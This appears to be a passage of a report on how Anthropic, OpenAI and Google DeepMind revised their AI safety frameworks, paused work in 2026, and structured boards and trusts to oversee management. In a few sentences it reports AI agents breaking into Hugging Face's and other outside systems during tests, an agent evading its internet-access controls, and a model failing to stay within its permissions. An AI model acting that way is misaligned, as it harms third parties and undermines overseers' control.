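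Once Anthropic's chief executive and the officer have approved a risk report, they must promptly send it to the board and the trust, which vote on it only if a marginal risk argument "plays a major role" in the decision. If the argument plays a smaller role, Anthropic only has to add an analysis of its competitors.

Version 3.0 also gave the unredacted report to all employees with ordinary clearance. Anthropic argued that employees could object if the public version left out too much. By the July 2026 edition, Anthropic promised the unredacted report only to "at least 200" employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest, but it now has to disclose every redaction in the public report. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

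California's SB 53, a transparency law for large AI developers, also requires a safety framework. Anthropic wrote one separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Mowshowitz complains that the company submits one framework for the law and another "for real". According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the legal framework has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. The Responsible Scaling Policy does cover some of those models, but it seems Anthropic can change that policy without answering to a regulator.

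### Revisions before 2026

Anthropic's original policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched degrees of capability to required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if its models were about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. In May 2025 it still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

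After a year under its own safety rules, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of them. One round of tests had finished three days late, for example, and some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders could hardly have found these lapses themselves. In three of the four cases, though, the company changed or clarified the rule. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also dropped a fixed safety margin that it didn't know how to measure.

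These reasons came from experience and are believable. Anthropic also concluded that none of the lapses had posed more than minimal risk, which is probably the closest it has come to citing its own good record when revising the policy.

Anthropic dropped two safety commitments in 2025 shortly before they would have applied. In March, it removed a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security measures to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees trying to steal a model. It first put ASL-3 into force on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

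Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the filters than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. This argument doesn't depend on the employees' good character, so the company's self-image need not have played a part. A company also reads a rule most closely when it is about to comply, so honest corrections will often come at that point. But outsiders had only eight days to object before ASL-3 took effect.

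### The pause commitment and its replacement

Version 3.0 was a much bigger change, because Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or release of a model capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Keep existing safeguards, report on risks, pursue the roadmap |
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever the required safeguards aren't ready | When it has a clear lead, or when all its competitors can show strong safeguards |
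| If a competitor is careless | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| If AI doubles the pace of AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic never fully defined | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all AI development, outside review |

The new duties to delay are narrow. Anthropic must hold back a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it has a significant lead. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead for these duties to apply.

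Anthropic must also hold back until its safeguards match those of its competitors, but only if all those competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk. It has therefore not promised to delay in a close race if even one competitor is careless, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic has since added that it remains free to pause and would "strongly consider" doing so.

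Some critics exaggerate how firm the old promise was. The 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version widened this exception to cover any case where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, admits in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but says the company could always revise the policy. He is right on both points, but Anthropic benefited from that impression for more than two years.

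### Anthropic's reasons and the timing

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone was competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and "responsible developers would lose ...". This assumes that Anthropic is one of the responsible developers. Any company could say that a pause would lose it customers, but only one with a safety-focused self-image would say that its pause would make the world less safe. Anthropic wrote this argument for staying ahead into version 3.0 of its safety rules.

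Anthropic's other reason was experience, and it wrote in the announcement that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. According to GovAI, one shortcoming was that reaching a threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a motive to deny that it had reached one. This is a good argument, but it is also an admission that Anthropic's staff might have judged their own models too leniently when the stakes were high.

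Anthropic said it was acting early, since the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". That was true in that it hadn't yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind, but it was getting close to triggering a requirement in its old rules. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned AI able to do the work of a junior researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write a formal case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the rules removed both the threshold and the obligation. The practical loss was small, because Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

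Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at least ASL-4 security, meant to protect models from theft by states, for any model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. METR has since found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed this threshold by mid-July. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the promise may therefore have been less than five months from taking effect, unless the company would have invoked its exception for careless competitors.

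In April, Anthropic said that the threshold meant a doubling of the pace of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. It called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. The stricter reading, based on productivity, would have mattered by the autumn if Kwa was right that AI had already more than doubled researchers' effective output. Since experiments also need computer chips, the pace of progress is probably the better measure of danger, but it also takes longer to double.

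Part of the policy seems to have come into force eventually. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic announced this around the time of its stock market debut. If that is accurate, the company declared itself subject to stricter rules at a commercially awkward moment, which counts in its favour.

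### GovAI's analysis and Khlaaf's objection

Two GovAI researchers disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy at first and later came to like it better. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Their reason is that breaking the old promise would have been a public scandal, while a risk report that admits high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. They also think a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have persuaded others to act.

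The researchers worry less about this than they might, because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept its promise to pause, it could have fallen behind or used the promise's exception, and using the exception would have tempted it to understate the risk. They think it did better to drop the promise openly and publish more about its models. They also point out that it lowered none of its existing safeguards.

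GovAI still wanted Anthropic to commit to more, such as a minimum number of staff for its roadmap goals or a board vote before it released its most capable models. It also argued that Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation if only collective action can solve the problem. The researchers feared that other companies would copy the looser rules but not the extra reporting.

Anthropic could instead have promised a limited delay, waiting six weeks at a threshold while it worked on safeguards and asked its competitors to do the same. Its conduct later in 2026 suggests that it could have managed this.

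Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, rejects the idea that the old policy made Anthropic safe. She says the company has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current products, including ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and to try to write malicious software. In her view, Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests and wanted to show that it was "open for business".

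She is right about the scope, because Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to separate rules. Her account of the motive is harder to test. Anthropic could have shown customers that it was open for business without starting a new series of reports about how dangerous its models are. But according to GovAI, version 3.0 removed the policy's references to cyberattacks without explanation. Within months, cyberattacks were the reason for one of Anthropic's least popular rules.

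### The reversal on zero data retention

Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept no record of their prompts or Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, these customers lost that option for the company's most capable line of models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days, partly to detect new kinds of cyberattack. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company wrote that the rule would be unpopular and would endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

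OpenAI announced a zero-retention option in August, and less than a month later Anthropic said it was working on a replacement for its data retention rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic began introducing the new system on 23 November, four days after its shares started trading.

Business customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can now keep it on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the conversations behind it. If the customer were the attacker, only the customer could read the evidence, although Anthropic could presumably still close the account.

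Anthropic changed this rule after it had taken effect, and competition is the most likely cause. Its staff had predicted the problem in writing, and the sequence of events matches their prediction. Still, the company developed the new system with more than 100 customers and kept some of the monitoring, and Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reports that the June rule still applies to customers who aren't businesses. Metz also reports that word of the new system was out by August, so work on it may have begun before OpenAI made its offer.

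### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI ruled out releasing any model that it still rated a high risk after adding safeguards. In April 2025, it replaced this rule with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk from highly capable models. It also added that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

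OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. That last condition lets OpenAI keep seeing itself as the careful company while it lowers its standards. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could be only slightly more careful than the least careful one and still feel responsible.

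OpenAI gave competition as its reason for the clause, and added it before it was needed. The company first treated a model as highly capable of helping with biological weapons three months later, in July 2025.

The changes of 2026 had a different cause. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This new evidence prompted OpenAI to revise its safety rules, but only after the existing ones had failed. Axios reported the planned rewrite in August.

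A safety threshold had some effect in August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks and paused internal work on the model unless that work met stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. In the February 2025 edition, it described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic used much the same structure a year later. Google has also tightened its framework, for example by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

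Of the three companies, Google DeepMind makes the weakest claim to special caution, yet it also made some of its safeguards depend on what the rest of the industry did. This suggests that all three made their rules conditional because of competition rather than self-image, since any company can see that its competitors may not stop.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Although all three frameworks allowed developers to continue if others did, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused post-training for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned such run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got around the controls on its internet access. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and running of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press reported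 that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this was mainly to protect the company's models from theft and improve their alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*). It also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, paused the general release of new ones, and introduced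 a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors.

| Measure | Stated reason | What outsiders can check | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Safety after the Hugging Face break-in | Only OpenAI's own account | Ended after two weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent evaded its internet controls | Only OpenAI's own account | When OpenAI is confident in its new safeguards |
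| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | The model exceeded its permissions in tests | That the model isn't on sale | When OpenAI decides |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | More time for security and alignment | A disclosure in its prospectus | January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slowing self-improvement | Nothing yet | After 14 days for each model, possibly longer in future |
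| Anthropic's staff reassignments | Security and monitoring | Only Anthropic's own figures | Anthropic has given no date |

Management at each company can reverse all of these measures without asking an outsider. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training begins. The writer accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic mentioned one of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. He has less faith in the 14-day wait, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capability research. Amodei has partly supported this criticism, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

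The cost of the delay is also uncertain. Amodei calls it very substantial, but ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway and that the prospectus had already told investors about the delay, so the rise is weak evidence either way. Anthropic also released new versions of two of its most capable models ten days before the listing. The company probably lost more from an earlier decision. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had likely lost much of a several-month lead.

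OpenAI paused after its agents had caused trouble, when carrying on would have been hard to defend to customers and legislators. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had led to Anthropic's delay, although its own models had broken into outside systems during tests earlier that year. If he is right, this is some of the better evidence that a safety-focused self-image can improve conduct, because Anthropic accepted a delay its policy did not require. But the self-image may be only part of the reason, since Anthropic was about to sell shares and was asking Congress for limits on the whole industry.

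Anthropic could easily settle some of these doubts. An embedded evaluator could publish the date pre-training began and confirm which research projects used each new model in its first 14 days. Neither disclosure would reveal how Anthropic trains its models.

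## Boards and trusts meant to overrule management

Management at OpenAI and Anthropic decided when the pauses of 2026 would start and end. Each company has a body above management meant to protect its mission, and Google DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get one. Such a body helps only if its members can find out what management is doing, are willing to disagree with it, and can make their decisions hold. OpenAI's board fired CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was reinstated within five days.

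### OpenAI's board and Toner's paper

By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. It set up a business that could take investment, capped investors' returns (initially at 100 times their stake), and put the non-profit's board in control of it. The directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors, and OpenAI advised investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The board chose its own members and could dismiss the chief executive.

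In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The board had strong powers but relied on executives for information. Toner later said that directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. This is the account of one director on the losing side of the dispute, although the board did cite a lack of candour as its reason for removing Altman.

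In October 2023 Toner and her colleagues Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about costly signals, which are promises or actions that others can believe because the sender would lose a lot by being insincere. Much of the paper concerns governments, but one passage compares AI companies. *Decoding Intentions* credits OpenAI with publishing a frank account of GPT-4's risks, but argues that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had set off a rush at other companies. It treats Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as a sign that the company wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

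According to the *New York Times*, Altman complained to Toner and told colleagues in an email that the paper had done damage while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic work. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. A person familiar with Altman's view told the *New Yorker* that he had been clumsy in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board.

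Most chief executives would object if a director praised a competitor in print during an investigation, so Altman's anger can be explained without a safety-focused self-image. Toner's position was unusual, however. At an ordinary company she would have owed loyalty to the shareholders, but at OpenAI she could argue that comparing the two companies' caution was part of her job.

The paper's comparison soon became outdated, because the delay of the first Claude was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do next. Anthropic had never publicly promised to keep holding models back, and Claude 3 was competing at the frontier five months after the paper came out.

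### Altman's removal and return

Toner's paper was one of several grievances. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

On 17 November 2023 the three outsiders and Sutskever dismissed Altman, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. They gave staff and investors almost no further explanation in the following days.

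Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. As TIME noted in *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, employees also had money at stake because they held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal. Toner and McCauley left the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed.

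Both sides said they were defending the mission. The directors wrote that OpenAI was structured to advance the mission and that they remained committed to that mission. The staff replied in their letter that the dismissal had "undermined our mission and company". They also complained that the board had told executives that letting the company collapse "would be consistent with the mission".

The directors' remark was defensible, because a charity that exists to make AI benefit humanity might have to close its business if the business became a danger. The staff could reply that a careful company does no good if it no longer exists, which is close to the argument for staying ahead of competitors. The mission was too broad to settle the matter, so the staff won because they could leave en masse. Sutskever voted for the dismissal on Friday and signed the staff letter on Monday.

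The directors also approached Anthropic. Dario Amodei turned down a proposal to merge the two companies, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). A merger would have resembled the help that OpenAI's Charter promises to a safety-conscious competitor. But nobody has shown that the directors had that promise in mind, and they also needed a chief executive.

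### The law firm's review and the safety committee

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not the report. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman then rejoined the board.

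The summary doesn't fully clear OpenAI on safety, though it seems to, because directors get most of their information through the chief executive and can't oversee safety if they can't believe him. Toner and McCauley had held about as much formal power as any overseer of an AI company. In *The Economist* that May, they wrote that companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called for regulation.

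OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee of its board the same month, shortly after Sutskever and Jan Leike left the company. Altman was one of its first members, so he was helping to oversee his own management of the company. He left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major models, and it can delay a release until they address its concerns.

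In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee has good reasons to keep the details secret, but disclosing how many times it had intervened would reveal very little about any model.

### The attorneys general and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would hold shares but no longer have control. Former employees, other charities and Elon Musk objected, but the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had the power to stop the plan. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if a charity gives up its assets for something other than its purpose.

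OpenAI backed down in May 2025, after talks with both offices, and announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The two attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead that October, on conditions:

- On safety and security, the business's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can halt a release that OpenAI's own rules would allow.
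- Its chairman may not sit on the business's board, but he can attend that board's meetings and see the safety information its members receive.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must have no seat on the business's board.

The Foundation owns about 26% of the business and can appoint and replace its directors. The weakness of this arrangement is that the two boards have mostly the same members. If the Foundation overruled the business, most Foundation directors would be reversing a decision they had made as directors of the business.

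Musk's lawsuit did less to change OpenAI. Musk, who was running a competitor, xAI, claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise to keep OpenAI a non-profit. After a trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The case made many private emails and notes public but did not lead to a ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

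A safety mission can be enforceable, but it matters who enforces it. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had the mission and the legal power, but investors and staff who threatened to leave for Microsoft defeated them. Staff had no similar leverage over two state officials, who in 2025 used the same mission to get most of what they asked for.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's arrangements well. Amodei had written most of OpenAI's Charter while he worked there, according to TIME. While OpenAI was in crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

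Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is weaker than OpenAI's old board. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. That would reassure investors, but it should be less comforting to people who hope the trust will stop a dangerous release. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, still thought a crisis like OpenAI's was possible at Anthropic.

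The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, currently four of seven. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the 2026 prospectus that gives the trust direct power to dismiss Amodei. But the directors the trust elects could presumably vote to dismiss him, as most boards can, and the trust could replace directors who refused.

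Anthropic's trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but it has a majority only when all four seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held each seat in early October 2026, based on the company's filings. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so its appointees held three of the six filled seats. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and an investor held the other three.

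The board was therefore split three to three, and the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. For at least four months, the trust could not have outvoted management on an ordinary question even if all its directors had agreed. The trustees could have fixed this by filling the seat. They let their majority lapse while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, though they had reason to take their time because the choice was important.

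Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Besides the risk reports, they receive advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. A *Wall Street Journal* report, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described a power to block major decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement could limit whom the trust may appoint.

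### How the founders and shareholders can change the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under the arrangements for its stock market listing, dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of the voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A single founder could now block dissolution, but if all seven agree, they need fewer outside votes than before.

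Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trust wanted to delay a model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and remove its control. After reading the prospectus, thezvi also concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He explains that employees vote on such special matters through their own class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

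This gives the most votes to employees who have pledged the most money, perhaps because they are the most devoted to the mission. They might defend the trust for that reason, or they might side with founders they admire, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

The founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. They hold these votes through a single share, and a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast them. In the filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

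Founders of technology companies often keep control when they sell shares. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta without claiming to be its moral steward, and Musk kept control of SpaceX. Anthropic's founders may have wanted no more control than Zuckerberg and Musk have. But they justify their control by their own fitness for the mission, a justification they would probably not accept from Altman. A trust is there partly to check their belief in that fitness.

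The trust also exempts Anthropic from an ordinary check on management. Because the trust controls most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The harm is limited, since the trust still elects its own directors.

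The trust should matter more once most of the founders have gone and their special share has expired. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer can't replace it all at once. The prospectus also contains provisions that keep directors bound to the public benefit purpose if someone outside the mission acquires the trust's share.

### What public benefit status adds

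In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate what it means for Anthropic to be a public benefit corporation. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken such doubts into account.

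The law allows directors to put the mission first but puts very little pressure on them to do so. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue if directors fail to weigh the mission, and at a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. A member of the public harmed by an Anthropic model could not sue on this ground. Courts also accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary sound judgement could approve.

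OpenAI's directors now have a stricter formal duty than Anthropic's, because they may not consider profit at all on safety questions. The attorneys general could demand this because OpenAI had started as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so no state official had the same power over it, and its founders didn't impose the rule on themselves.

### Who sits on the trust

TheWrap reported that at least two of the trust's trustees had ties to effective altruism in 2023. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people who fear AI disasters. Both trustees have since left. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trustees in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve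 chairman Ben Bernanke; and astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was vacant.

None of the trustees made a career in AI safety. thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its members may be harder to impress than people from the founders' social circles, and Stubbs has spent his career judging uncertain evidence. But trustees who aren't specialists depend more on management to explain what a test result means.

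The vacancy arose because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been an excellent trustee, but trustees who can hope for senior jobs at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A waiting period of about two years would remove that reason with little downside.

The directors have financial ties that the trustees don't. Hastings holds 9,410 shares as stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. He can't take that money back, but he presumably wants the fund to do well.

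Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check" on how the company develops and uses AI when announcing Bernanke's appointment. Daniela Amodei said in the announcement that his judgement would make the company better at anticipating AI's economic effects. Advising management is different from checking it, and a trustee can give advice for years without anyone learning whether he would act as a check.

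There is no public record of the trust overruling management. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay its Mythos model for several months, but that they felt they were ahead of competitors at the time. The delay shows that the trust can support management when it is cautious, but not what the trust would do if management were incautious.

### A critique of Anthropic's governance and the replies

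In a November 2025 post on forums where many AI safety researchers write, a critic argued that Anthropic would remain untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The critic told readers to ask whether Anthropic's leaders would base decisions on the formal rules or on what they cared about, and to judge by the company's past actions.

Part of the evidence was that two early investors had come away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and in 2024 it did. The critic also listed lobbying against strong regulation, non-disparagement agreements with departing staff, and promises that had disappeared from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

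The critic also noted that investors' agreements might prevent the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive, and had found no sign that Hastings cared much about catastrophic risk. Investors had influence even without votes. Amodei had written in an internal message that the hope of future investment would give the Gulf states some soft power, though he meant to hold firm. Unnamed people familiar with the leaders' thinking also told the critic that breaches of the scaling policy hardly mattered, because leaders did not base their decisions on its wording. This would be the most serious charge if true, but it is also the hardest for anyone else to check.

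The replies were often better than a simple defence of the company. One commenter, who disclosed that most of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, objected that "untrustworthy" was too vague without a comparison to other AI developers or to companies in general. He wrote that leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that a good critic names the standard the company should have met. This is fair, but several of the critic's examples do name a standard, since a company that changes a policy can at least announce the change.

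Another commenter thought it was a mistake to talk about trusting a company, because a company is made up of many people who want different things. He agreed that many employees had trusted Anthropic's leaders too much, and thought the leaders had been either dishonest or very bad at predicting their own behaviour when they talked about the frontier. But he was glad that staff had not pressed harder, because people in AI safety often hold strong opinions that turn out to be wrong, and he thought it had probably been good that Anthropic pushed the frontier.

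The same commenter worried more about a difference in judgment that better rules wouldn't fix. He thinks Anthropic's leaders are much less afraid than he is of models developing dangerous goals, and that they would go ahead on ambiguous evidence where he would stop. Even honest trustees would let them if they shared the leaders' estimate of the danger. It therefore matters that overseers are independent of the company's opinions as well as its money.

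An Anthropic employee who works on alignment answered that he had non-public information that supported the opposite conclusion, and that he had written down in advance what would make him resign. Writing down such conditions is a safeguard against gradually making one compromise after another. But readers couldn't examine his information, and one replied that such comments amounted to asking for deference. Inside the company, too, an employee's private conditions for resigning can't replace a director's vote.

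Others thought the two sides disagreed mainly about the risk of disaster. If the risk is fairly low, Anthropic compares well with its competitors and its lapses are ordinary, but if the risk is high, being better than OpenAI is not very reassuring.

Events since then have supported both sides. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, much as the critic would have predicted, although it did so openly. But it also voluntarily delayed its next training run, which is hard to reconcile with the view that its leaders care only about the race.

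### Google DeepMind's ethics board and bid for independence

DeepMind's founders asked for oversight before anyone else in the industry. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never published the board's members or powers.

According to several later accounts, the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Two of its members, Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, were among the backers of OpenAI when it launched that December. Google then had a reason not to share its plans with them, and the board lapsed. Its members cared about the same risks as DeepMind's founders, but at least one distrusted Google enough to help found a competitor.

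The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021, citing people familiar with the talks, that they wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff that spring. Google was paying for nearly everything and had recently written off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have resigned in protest but had little else to bargain with.

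DeepMind did have one fairly independent panel. In 2016 it invited a group of outsiders to review its health work, after critics objected to its use of British hospital patients' records. The reviewers published two annual reports, which included some criticism. The panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would move the health team into a new division.

DeepMind now has internal councils on responsibility and on the safety of very advanced AI. Employees run them, and Google has the final say. In February 2025 Google removed its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-signed the explanation, which included the argument that democracies should lead in AI. An ethics board with a vote might have agreed with him, but it would have had to consider the ban that DeepMind negotiated in 2014.

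### What a shared mission does to overseers

| Body | Who chooses its members | Main power | Main source of information | Known case of overruling management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | The board | Dismissing the chief executive | Executives | Dismissed Altman, who returned in five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Halting a release | Company briefings and access to board meetings | None made public |
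| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Electing and removing most directors | Risk reports and notice of certain actions | None made public |
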